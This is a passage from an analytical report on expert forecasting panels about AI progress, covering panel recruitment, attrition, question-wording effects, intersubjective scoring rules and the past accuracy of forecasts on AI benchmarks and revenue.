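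That is reassuring about the measured traits, but a small group can't change the overall result much even if its views are unusual. Suppose lab employees give an event a 40% chance and everyone else gives it 20%. Raising the lab employees' share of the panel from 8% to 18% moves the mean only from 21.6% to 23.6%. Weighting also can't correct for traits that nobody recorded. If people who think AI is too unpredictable to forecast tend to ignore the invitation, the panel will look more confident than the profession is.

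A low response rate is a bigger problem for a claim about what experts believe than for a forecast. The claim that "most AI experts expect" something is justified only if the panel represents AI experts. But an unrepresentative panel may forecast more accurately than the whole profession would, if the people who reply know more or think harder.

### What do economists disagree about?

Experts may disagree about AI's economic effects because they disagree about how capable AI will become or about what capable AI would do to the economy. A panel organiser who knows the source of the disagreement can look for the right expertise. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two sources in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

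Several members of the LEAP team worked on this study, but its panel was quite different. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed the survey. Excluding respondents who didn't meet the study's criteria left 69 economists, 27 AI industry employees and 25 policy researchers. Economists made up 57% of the experts, compared with 20% in LEAP, and there was no separate group of computer scientists. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

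The economists who took part were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited. Only two came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel Prize winners. Weighting the answers to correct for experience and continent made little difference to most of the main results, but it made some long-range forecasts of the share of adults in the labour force noticeably more extreme.

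Participants gave probabilities for three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks. Participants then forecast economic growth and other outcomes, overall and for each scenario.

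The researchers then used a standard result about variance:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group averages

They applied it twice, grouping the forecasts first by scenario and then by forecaster, which divides the variation in forecasts into four parts.

| Source of variation among economists | Growth, 2030 | Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
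| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variation comes from the uncertainty that individual economists express about their own forecasts. Their disagreements with one another are almost entirely about how AI of a given ability would affect the economy.

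Disagreement about the scenarios matters so little because these economists don't expect rapid AI progress to change growth much. The middle half of them gave the rapid scenario a probability between about 7% and 20%. Their median forecast for annual growth up to 2030 was 3.3% in that scenario and 2.5% overall. Raising the scenario's probability from 7% to 20% therefore adds only about 0.1 percentage points to expected growth. Within the rapid scenario, the middle half of the growth forecasts ran from 2.9% to 4.5%.

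The method has some weaknesses. The researchers combined the slow and moderate scenarios for this analysis, so disagreement about which of the two is more likely counts as disagreement about economics. This probably doesn't change the conclusion, because the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were 2.0% and 2.6%, and a rough calculation suggests that disagreement about their probabilities explains about 2 of the 16 percentage points in the table. Karger and colleagues also note that two people may imagine different AI systems when they read the same scenario, and so appear to disagree about economics when they actually disagree about AI.

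The result suggests that a panel on economic growth should include people who know how quickly businesses adopt new technology, not only people who know what AI will be able to do. But the result depends on who answered. Some writers have suggested that advanced AI could raise annual growth to around 30%. If economists expected the rapid scenario to add 20 percentage points to growth, raising its probability from 7% to 20% would raise expected growth by 2.6 points, and disagreement about how likely it is would matter a great deal. The AI industry and policy experts in the study already expected faster growth in the rapid scenario than the economists did, with a median forecast of 5.3% a year around 2050 compared with 3.5%.

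LEAP's panellists answered a shorter version of Karger and colleagues' survey in February 2026. They gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the original participants did, but their economic forecasts were similar. Timing may explain some of the difference, because the original survey opened in October 2025 and AI had advanced since then.

The choice of panel made a much bigger difference to views on what the government should do than to forecasts. The median economist forecast 2.5% growth up to 2030, and the median member of the public forecast 2.4%. But 13.7% of economists supported a government job guarantee, compared with 57.1% of the public. A panel made up only of economists may therefore give very different policy recommendations from a wider group, even if their forecasts agree.

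### Should employees of AI companies take part?

Employees of AI companies may know how an unreleased model performs or how much computing power their company has ordered. This knowledge should help most with questions about the next year or so, when companies will release systems they are already developing. It is less useful for forecasting economic growth, if Karger and colleagues are right about where the disagreement lies.

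Employees also have interests that may bias their answers. Those who own shares in their company benefit if investors expect rapid progress, while those who worry about regulation may have a reason to play down the risks. Confidentiality rules may also prevent employees from using what they know. LEAP's accuracy prizes reward honest forecasts, but they are probably small compared with the value of an employee's shares.

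LEAP's industry employees did not systematically forecast faster progress than the other experts. The panel as a whole also expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies, who were predicting human-level or superhuman AI by dates ranging from 2026 to 2029. So there is little sign that employees repeat their bosses' public predictions. But only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. That is too few to rule out a moderate difference between people at these companies and everyone else, and the employees who replied may not be typical.

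The case for including AI company employees is strong when a panel is forecasting what AI will be able to do, especially if the organiser publishes the result with and without their answers. It is weaker when the panel is judging a law that would restrict those companies. For those judgments, the organiser could instead ask employees for facts, such as the cost of a safety test, and give those facts to a panel with no financial stake in the answer.

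### When panellists leave

Experts also drop out of long-running panels. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Murphy and colleagues say that the number of experts fell by 23% between the first and second waves and by another 4% in the third. The 23% figure seems too high, because at most 339 experts can have completed the first wave, and a fall from 339 to 277 is 18%. In February 2026, 231 experts answered. The panel was still running that summer, when it collected answers over three weeks for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

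When experts drop out, a panel can seem to change its mind. Suppose 150 experts give an event a 10% chance and another 150 give it 30%, so the mean is 20%. If 100 people then leave, 80 of them from the 10% group, the mean rises to 23% even though nobody has changed their forecast.

This became a practical problem for LEAP in its eighth wave, when the organisers first repeated a question from wave one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents the results. The simplest safeguard is to compare only the answers of people who responded both times. Any change then reflects people changing their minds, but the comparison covers only those who stayed, who may be more interested in AI than those who left.

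Keeping the same panel is best for measuring how views change, but recruiting new members is better for finding out what experts think now, because AI is growing so quickly that the original lists soon leave out prominent people. An organiser can do both by reporting new members' answers separately at first.

### Reputation or track record?

LEAP's organisers chose most experts by reputation and superforecasters by forecasting record, which usually meant finishing in the top 2% of the IARPA forecasting tournament in at least one year.

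The argument for using a track record is that it measures the skill the organiser wants. A researcher can have thousands of citations without ever making a forecast that anyone could check. Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years, so their success wasn't just luck. But their record on short-range questions about world politics may be a poor guide to their accuracy on AI ten years ahead. In an earlier tournament, both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress up to 2025.

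Murphy and colleagues ran a small test of whether people with better forecasting records have different views about AI. They split 832 members of the public into a more accurate and a less accurate half, based on 24 earlier questions about events less than six months away, such as the closing price of Meta's shares. The two halves did not differ significantly on half of the 68 forecasts about AI. The more accurate half expected less progress on 28% of the forecasts and more on 22%. Choosing members of the public by their record would therefore not have pushed the forecasts consistently in either direction. The test can't show which half's AI forecasts were better, because that depends on what happens.

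An organiser who selects AI experts by their record on AI questions needs enough resolved questions to tell skill from luck. If all 339 LEAP experts guessed at random on ten yes-or-no questions, three or four would probably get at least nine right. An organiser who picked them would have a panel with no skill despite its excellent record.

Reputation is easier to use at short notice, since organisers can look up publications and jobs in an afternoon. Well-known experts may also persuade ministers more easily and know technical details that generalists miss. For a rapid panel, organisers could choose specialists by their knowledge of the exact question, add a group of superforecasters, and publish the two groups' forecasts separately. If the forecasts differ, the reasons each group gives may show whether the specialists know something the superforecasters don't or have overlooked how often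 similar predictions failed.

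## How much does the wording of a question change the answer?

The wording of a question can change a panel's forecast more than the choice of experts does. In a large survey of AI researchers, two descriptions of full automation led to forecasts 69 years apart. Psychologists call such differences framing effects, and Sarma and colleagues list them among the main limits of expert surveys on AI.

### Percentages and odds

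In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. People who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of events such as being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second.

The outcome won't show whether 5% or 1 in 15 million was the better forecast. If humanity survives, the first gets a Brier score of 0.0025, which looks excellent, and the second gets a score of practically zero.

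The institute changed the answer format and added examples at the same time, so we can't tell which mattered more. Commenters on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* disagreed. One suspected the examples, because a list of very unlikely events suggests that the answer should be a very low probability too. Another expected the gap to persist with few examples, because people usually see odds used for lotteries and percentages used for elections. An organiser could find out by using four groups, one for each combination of percentages or odds, with or without examples.

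A LEAP author has argued that the result reflects a problem with measuring very small probabilities, and that critics shouldn't treat it as typical of framing effects. That seems right for most forecasts about AI. Someone who thinks an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance may round it up to 1% when asked for a percentage, but someone who thinks it has a 30% chance has no reason to round. The result also comes from members of the public, and specialists may be more used to small probabilities.

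AI researchers' answers about catastrophe vary with the wording too, though far less. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by the research group AI Impacts, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to AI leading to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median estimate was 5% for AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, and 10% for the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control AI. Losing control of AI is one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second estimate should not be higher than the first. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but a government that saw only the second result would think researchers were twice as worried.

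### Tasks and occupations

The same survey produced the best-known framing effect in AI forecasting, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), an earlier version of the paper. The organisers asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do the job better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

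If an occupation is just a set of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. People may give a later date for occupations because "every task" makes them think of a list of separate problems, while "every occupation" makes them think of a surgeon or a teacher, whose work involves judgement, trust and responsibility for the whole job.

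The 69-year gap can't be attributed to the words "task" and "occupation" alone, because the two sets of questions differed in other ways. The researchers who forecast occupations first considered several specific jobs, which may have reminded them how hard some jobs are to automate. Only those who forecast tasks were told to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption. The survey's organisers did not know what caused the gap.

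The wording also affected how much researchers seemed to have changed their minds. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the predicted date for tasks moved 13 years earlier, while the predicted date for occupations moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. The same two surveys could therefore be used to argue that researchers' expectations had shifted moderately or that they had been transformed.

People who cite the survey often give only the earlier date. Karger and colleagues, for example, mention 2047 in their review of previous surveys. That accurately reports the answer to one question, but a minister could mistake it for the year when researchers expect AI to replace all workers.

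### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

An organiser can ask about dates in two ways. In the fixed-probability format, the organiser names a probability, such as 50%, and the expert gives the year by which the event has that chance of happening. In the fixed-year format, the organiser names a year and the expert gives the probability that the event will happen by then.

Suppose an expert thinks a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by 2045. The expert should answer "2045" when asked for the year by which the chance reaches 50%, and "50%" when asked for the chance of arrival by 2045. Both answers express the same belief, so the question's format should make no difference.

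People tend to give later forecasts in the fixed-year format. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, the organisers asked researchers how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of machines doing every task, and the median answer was 40. When they asked for the chance within 40 years, the median answer was only 30%. In the later surveys, the organisers again used both formats, fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The resulting date is a compromise between the two formats. That may be sensible, but it doesn't show which format better captures what researchers believe.

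Another weakness of the fixed-probability format is that an expert who thinks a milestone has a 30% chance of never arriving can't name the year by which it is 90% likely. LEAP's organisers avoided this problem in the spring of 2026 by asking about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two steps. They defined AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th percentile of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. They first asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. They then asked when this would happen, if it did.

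The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a probability of 80% and a year of 2050. It would be easy to read this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. But the second answer assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, so the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. Experts gave a conditional chance of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the date would be around 2057. (This is approximate, because it combines medians from separate questions.)

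The same survey included a fixed-date question and a fixed-target question about one test. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, based on how long the tasks take human experts. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and gave a 50% chance that it would reach 8 hours by 2030.

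The first forecast implies that the record would double about every seven months for the rest of 2026. Together, the two forecasts imply that it would then double only every two and a half to three years. The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, but some of the difference may come from the format, since people may extend a recent trend when asked about this December and become more cautious when asked to name a year. The organiser could show experts what their two answers imply together and ask whether they meant it. One of Anthropic's models had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May, before the survey closed.

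### The LEAP scenario question

A question in LEAP's first wave shows how easily the meaning of an answer can change between the questionnaire and the headline. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, which Karger and colleagues later reused. In the rapid scenario, for example, AI can write prize-winning novels and finish years of research in days or weeks. The organisers asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched the general level of AI progress. The experts' average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

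In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues presented these shares as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario. The original text of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's online announcement, left out the comparison between scenarios and gave a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Readers on the forum where the announcement appeared raised two objections to this. First, a scenario can be the best match of three without describing the world well. Second, and more seriously, a share of votes isn't a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure the candidate will be elected.

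To see the difference, imagine an expert who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of the panel to recognise it and choose "rapid". If it doesn't happen, the expert still expects 20% to choose "rapid", because people will disagree about what AI can do. The expected share is:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

The same expert would give a different answer to each of these questions, or the same answer for a different reason.

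| Question | The expert's answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 23% |
| What share of the panel should we expect to choose "rapid"? | 36% |

The second answer is 23% because "rapid" would win with 90% of the votes but lose with 20%, since at least one other scenario would then have 40% or more. If the expert were less sure how the panel would vote, the first two answers could differ too.

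The best answer to LEAP's question also depends on how the organisers score it. If they square the error, the best answer is the expected share, 36%. If they use the absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the result, it is the median, which is 20% because there is a 77% chance that the share will be 20%. An answer of 20% would miss by 16 percentage points on average, compared with about 25 for an answer of 36%. The institute scores this question by squared error, but probably few panellists have worked out how that affects their best answer.

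A reader also cannot infer what experts believed from the reported 23% alone. Let b be the probability an expert gives to rapid progress, h the share of people who will choose "rapid" if it happens, and f the share who will choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is s = bh + (1 − b)f, so b = (s − f)/(h − f), which depends on h and f as well as s.

| Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Belief implied by an answer of 23% |
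|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 70% | 5% | 28% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |

The calculation assumes that experts answered the question as written, but at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted that he had not. The scenario descriptions made the question more than three pages long, and the organisers excluded another question, about students' use of AI, because so many people misunderstood it. If most experts just gave their probability of rapid progress, the original headline may have described their beliefs better than a literal reading of the question would, but nobody can tell from the answers alone whether they did.

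The institute had corrected its report and announcement by early December 2025. *Introducing LEAP* now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

The authors defended asking about the panel's votes because such forecasts can be scored by counting the votes, even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. They also argued that the question helps separate an expert's forecast from personal stubbornness, since a panellist who will call progress "rapid" whatever happens can still give a useful forecast of what everyone else will say. They pointed out that this was one question in a long report whose main findings each had other support.

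The last point is fair, since the experts' other answers also implied much slower progress than the heads of AI companies were predicting. But a single answer combines an expert's view of AI with their view of the panel. Someone who expects half the panel to choose "rapid" may think that rapid progress has a 50% chance and the panel will judge it perfectly, or that the panellists will vote more or less at random. One critic suggested also asking for the expert's own probability of rapid progress, and for the share of the panel they think would recognise it if it happened. This would take longer, but the organisers could score the questions about the panel and report the expert's belief separately.

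### A menu of three scenarios

Critics also objected to the choice of scenarios. Panellists had no way to say that AI would progress less than in the slow scenario, which already assumed considerable progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and can make a song as good as a record label's. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, though slowly and with occasional help.

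One critic thought the slow scenario described something close to AGI, with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving by 2030. Murphy and colleagues described the same scenario as progress levelling off close to current abilities, and some people told the organisers that AI had already reached it. The METR results make the critic's figure look much too low for programming, although household robots may take longer. Because people read the scenario so differently, two experts could both choose "slow" while expecting very different futures.

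The authors replied that "best matching" also covers progress slower than the slow scenario or faster than the rapid one, and that they had told panellists to expect uneven progress. Adding more scenarios would have lengthened an already long question and probably led to more careless answers. These points support using the question to sort forecasts into three broad groups, but calling a demanding scenario "slow" may still have made panellists think that at least this much progress was normal.

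The number of options can also affect the answers. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) found that people drift towards giving every option on a list an equal probability. Suppose an expert privately gives rapid progress a 10% chance but moves halfway towards an equal split. With three scenarios, the expert would answer about 22%. If the organiser added a fourth scenario for little or no progress, the equal share would fall from 33% to 25%, and the expert would answer 17.5% despite having the same view of rapid progress.

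Karger and colleagues asked instead for the probability that each scenario would be a panel's most common choice. They also told participants to consider how AI might develop and how experts might disagree about it. Economists gave the rapid scenario 14.0% on average. The clearer wording is unlikely to explain all of the drop from LEAP's 23%, because when LEAP's panellists later answered Karger and colleagues' survey, their median for rapid progress was still 20%, compared with 10% among the original experts. Karger and colleagues had also shown participants LEAP's earlier averages, which could have pulled their answers towards those figures.

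### Why score forecasts against other people's answers?

LEAP's question uses intersubjective resolution, which scores answers against what a group of people later says. Organisers use it when no outside fact will settle a question, or when the fact will come too late for them to reward anyone. It lets them offer prizes for judging whether AI has made people better at solving problems, as well as for forecasting next year's benchmark scores.

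A panel that votes in 2030 will at least have seen what AI can do by then. Other forms of intersubjective resolution compare forecasts with those that other people make at about the same time. They give a score within days but add no new evidence about the outcome.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed rewarding forecasters for predicting another group's forecasts. An organiser might divide skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how close they come to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and reason well, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the right one.

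In an experiment on questions with known outcomes, people paid this way forecast about as accurately as people paid for accuracy. This is good evidence that the method can motivate people as much as an ordinary prize. It is weaker evidence about forecasts for 2050, because predicting the other team's forecasts leads to the truth only if that team has some way of finding it.

Suppose both teams rely on the same misleading benchmark and give a milestone a 40% chance when the right figure is 10%. If one forecaster notices the problem and reports 10%, her squared error against the other team's forecast is 0.09. If she reports 40%, it is zero, so reciprocal scoring rewards her for repeating the mistake. An AI company employee who has seen an unreleased model faces a similar problem. The other team can't know about the model, so the employee scores better by ignoring what they learned from it,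 even though that information made them worth inviting.

Proxy scoring uses a stand-in for the outcome, such as the average forecast of the other participants. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) developed it in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*. If p is a person's forecast and x is the stand-in, the score is (p − x)², and its expected value is:

(p − average of x)² + variance of x

As with the Brier score, only the first term depends on the forecast, so forecasters do best by reporting the value they expect x to have on average. If the stand-in is right on average, that value is also the true probability.

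Comparing forecasters takes fewer questions when they are scored against a group's average forecast instead of real outcomes, because the average is much less noisy than an event that either happens or doesn't. Suppose an event's true chance is 30%, and one forecaster says 30% and another 40%. Under squared-error scoring, the first should do better by 0.01 per question. With real outcomes, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so an organiser needs around 340 such questions before the expected gap is twice its standard error. If the group's average forecast is centred on 30% with a standard deviation of only 10 percentage points, the standard deviation of the score difference falls to 0.02, and 16 questions are enough.

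Witkowski and colleagues tested the method on data from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament and found that it competed well with ordinary scoring when there were few questions, as is usual for an AI panel. However, the average forecast used as a stand-in was fairly good in that tournament. If the group's average is 40% when the true chance is 30%, the worse of the two forecasters gets the better score. Asking more questions of the same kind then only makes the organiser more confident in the wrong person.

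The "surprisingly popular" rule is meant for cases where most people are wrong but a minority knows the right answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) introduced it in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give it. The organiser then picks the answer that is more common than people predicted.

Prelec and colleagues illustrate the rule with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect many others to get it wrong. Suppose that 60% say yes and predict on average that 80% will say yes, while 40% say no and predict on average that 70% will say yes. The average prediction across both groups is that 76% will say yes. Only 60% do, so "no" is more popular than predicted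 and the rule picks it.

The researchers tried the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesion diagnosis and artwork prices. Across these tasks, it made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote. All the questions had answers that somebody could already know. This makes the rule promising for judging what an existing AI system can do, where a few specialists may have tested something that others have only read about. It is harder to apply to a forecast for 2035, because there may be no informed minority.

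The rule gives weight to knowledge that other people lack, whereas reciprocal scoring encourages people to leave such knowledge out. But it can't detect an error that everyone makes. If all thirty experts say that a milestone will arrive by 2030 and expect their colleagues to agree, no answer is surprisingly popular, and the rule returns the panel's shared view.

### Testing the wording before using the answer

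An organiser can measure the effect of wording by randomly giving half the experts one version of a question and half another. This takes no extra time, but a rapid panel is usually too small for it. With two groups of 15 and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points in individual forecasts, the true difference would have to be about 20 points for an 80% chance of detecting it. It would be better to test the wording on a few hundred other people first, although they may misunderstand it in different ways from the experts. LEAP reports that it is running tests of this kind within its much larger panel.

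Another method is to ask the same person related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. Karger and colleagues checked whether the probabilities of the three scenarios added up to 100% and whether the forecasts for each scenario were consistent with the overall forecast. They then invited people with inconsistent answers to revise them. The revisions changed the combined forecasts little, which suggests that arithmetic mistakes had not distorted them much. This method can't detect when someone misunderstands the question in the same way throughout.

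Repeating a question word for word helps measure change, because if the wording makes everyone's answer too high by the same amount, the error disappears when the organiser subtracts the old answer from the new one. LEAP's organisers did this with a ten-point scale for the impact of technologies, which puts credit cards at level 7 and electricity at 8. Among experts who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the average expected impact of AI by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Among superforecasters it rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The wording can't explain these increases by itself, though it may still have affected their size, as it seems to have done when AI Impacts' two dates moved by 13 and 48 years.

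## How accurate have expert panels been about AI progress?

Expert panels have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests of ability. Their record on other outcomes, such as company revenue and public opinion, is more mixed. The evidence is limited because only a few dozen forecasts have reached the dates they were made for, and many of those depend on the same two or three years of fast progress.

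### The 2022 tournament

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* provides the fullest record. In the tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months in 2022 forecasting threats to humanity, with incentives for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Unlike a rapid panel, the participants had months to deliberate, so haste can't explain their errors.

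Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025. The organisers scored those 38 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
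|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The domain experts came closer on all four, but this may not mean that they understood AI better. People who choose to work on a technology may simply expect more of it, which helps their accuracy only when the technology advances quickly. The experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology, where progress was slow, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01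 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

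However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and it did not beat the trend rule. The questions favoured the simple rules, since many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On the AI benchmarks, a forecast of no change would presumably have done worse than either group.

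To learn whose views about the distant future deserve more trust, the institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of how likely various catastrophes were by 2100. The correlations were close to zero, meaning the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest. This may partly reflect how few questions there were, but for now a government can't settle a dispute about long-run AI risk by checking which side has the better short-run record. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

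### One-year forecasts for 2025

Forecasts in a later survey were much more accurate on benchmarks. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress over the following year, and 421 replied. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared their median forecasts with what happened.

| Test | Best score at the end of 2024 | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
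|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four tests with percentage scores, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 points. A forecast of no change would have missed by 30 points. The largest error was on Cybench, where the forecasters were 20 points too low. Some had assumed that AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test, because such scores would bring scrutiny. Others had pointed to how hard the tasks were without working out where the existing trend would lead.

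The same people did worse on outcomes outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Part of the revenue error came from the questionnaire, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that included an OpenAI number from August 2024. By the end of that year, the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would give about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. Using that figure might have closed around 40% of the gap between the forecast and actual revenue. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, faster than most respondents thought plausible.

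The survey also covered OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its own models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for helping people make biological, chemical or similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for those forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, although three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' skill. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

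### Horizon, date or type of question?

The two surveys differ most obviously in their forecast horizon. The tournament's participants last updated their forecasts in October 2022 and were predicting results up to mid-2025, while AI Digest's respondents looked only one year ahead. Errors in expected growth rates compound. If a panel expects something to double each year and it triples instead, the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.5 after one year and 3.4 after three.

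But short-term forecasts can also be inaccurate. AI Digest's respondents were off by nearly half in their revenue forecast. In the spring of 2026, an AI system almost reached the LEAP panel's median forecast for the end of the year before the survey had closed.

The date of a forecast may matter as well. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its participants had seen much less of what large language models could do. By contrast, some of AI Digest's respondents had just seen OpenAI's o3 raise the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. But LEAP's panellists, who began forecasting in mid-2025 with even more evidence, still set their benchmark forecasts too low.

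AI Digest's respondents did better on benchmarks than on revenue because they could extend a published series of benchmark scores but had little data on real-world effects. The type of question can't explain why they did better than the tournament's participants, who were also forecasting benchmarks.

The two surveys also recruited very different people. AI Digest found its respondents mainly through social media and its newsletter. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Such a group will look skilled in any year when progress is fast. However, respondents who expected such machines after 2030 were at least as accurate as those who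 expected them sooner. But 90% of all respondents expected them by 2040, so the survey included few strong sceptics.

The most likely explanation seems to be a combination of when the groups were surveyed and how their members were recruited. A fair test would ask both kinds of group the same questions at the same time, preferably in a year when progress slowed.

### The Millennium Prize question

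In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its panel how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven famous math problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The middle half of the forecasts for 2030 ranged from 10% to 50%.

A year later, in September 2026, OpenAI's AI agents solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The solution does not yet count under the rules of the question, so it does not yet show that the experts were far too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that the Clay Institute must first recognise the solution, which requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait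 of at least two years after that, and general acceptance among mathematicians. If AI only assisted, five specialists must also agree that its contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI.

The earliest possible date for recognition is therefore September 2028, so the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve "no". An expert who gave it 10% will get an excellent Brier score of 0.01, while one who foresaw the breakthrough but overlooked the rules, and so answered 90%, will get 0.81.

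The median forecast of 10% was too high for the question as worded, because a solution had to be in print by the end of 2025, only a few months after the survey, to count by the end of 2027. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the institute's interview, noticed this and answered 2%. The median suggests that many experts were thinking about the mathematics and not about the prize committee, and as a forecast of the mathematics it was too low.

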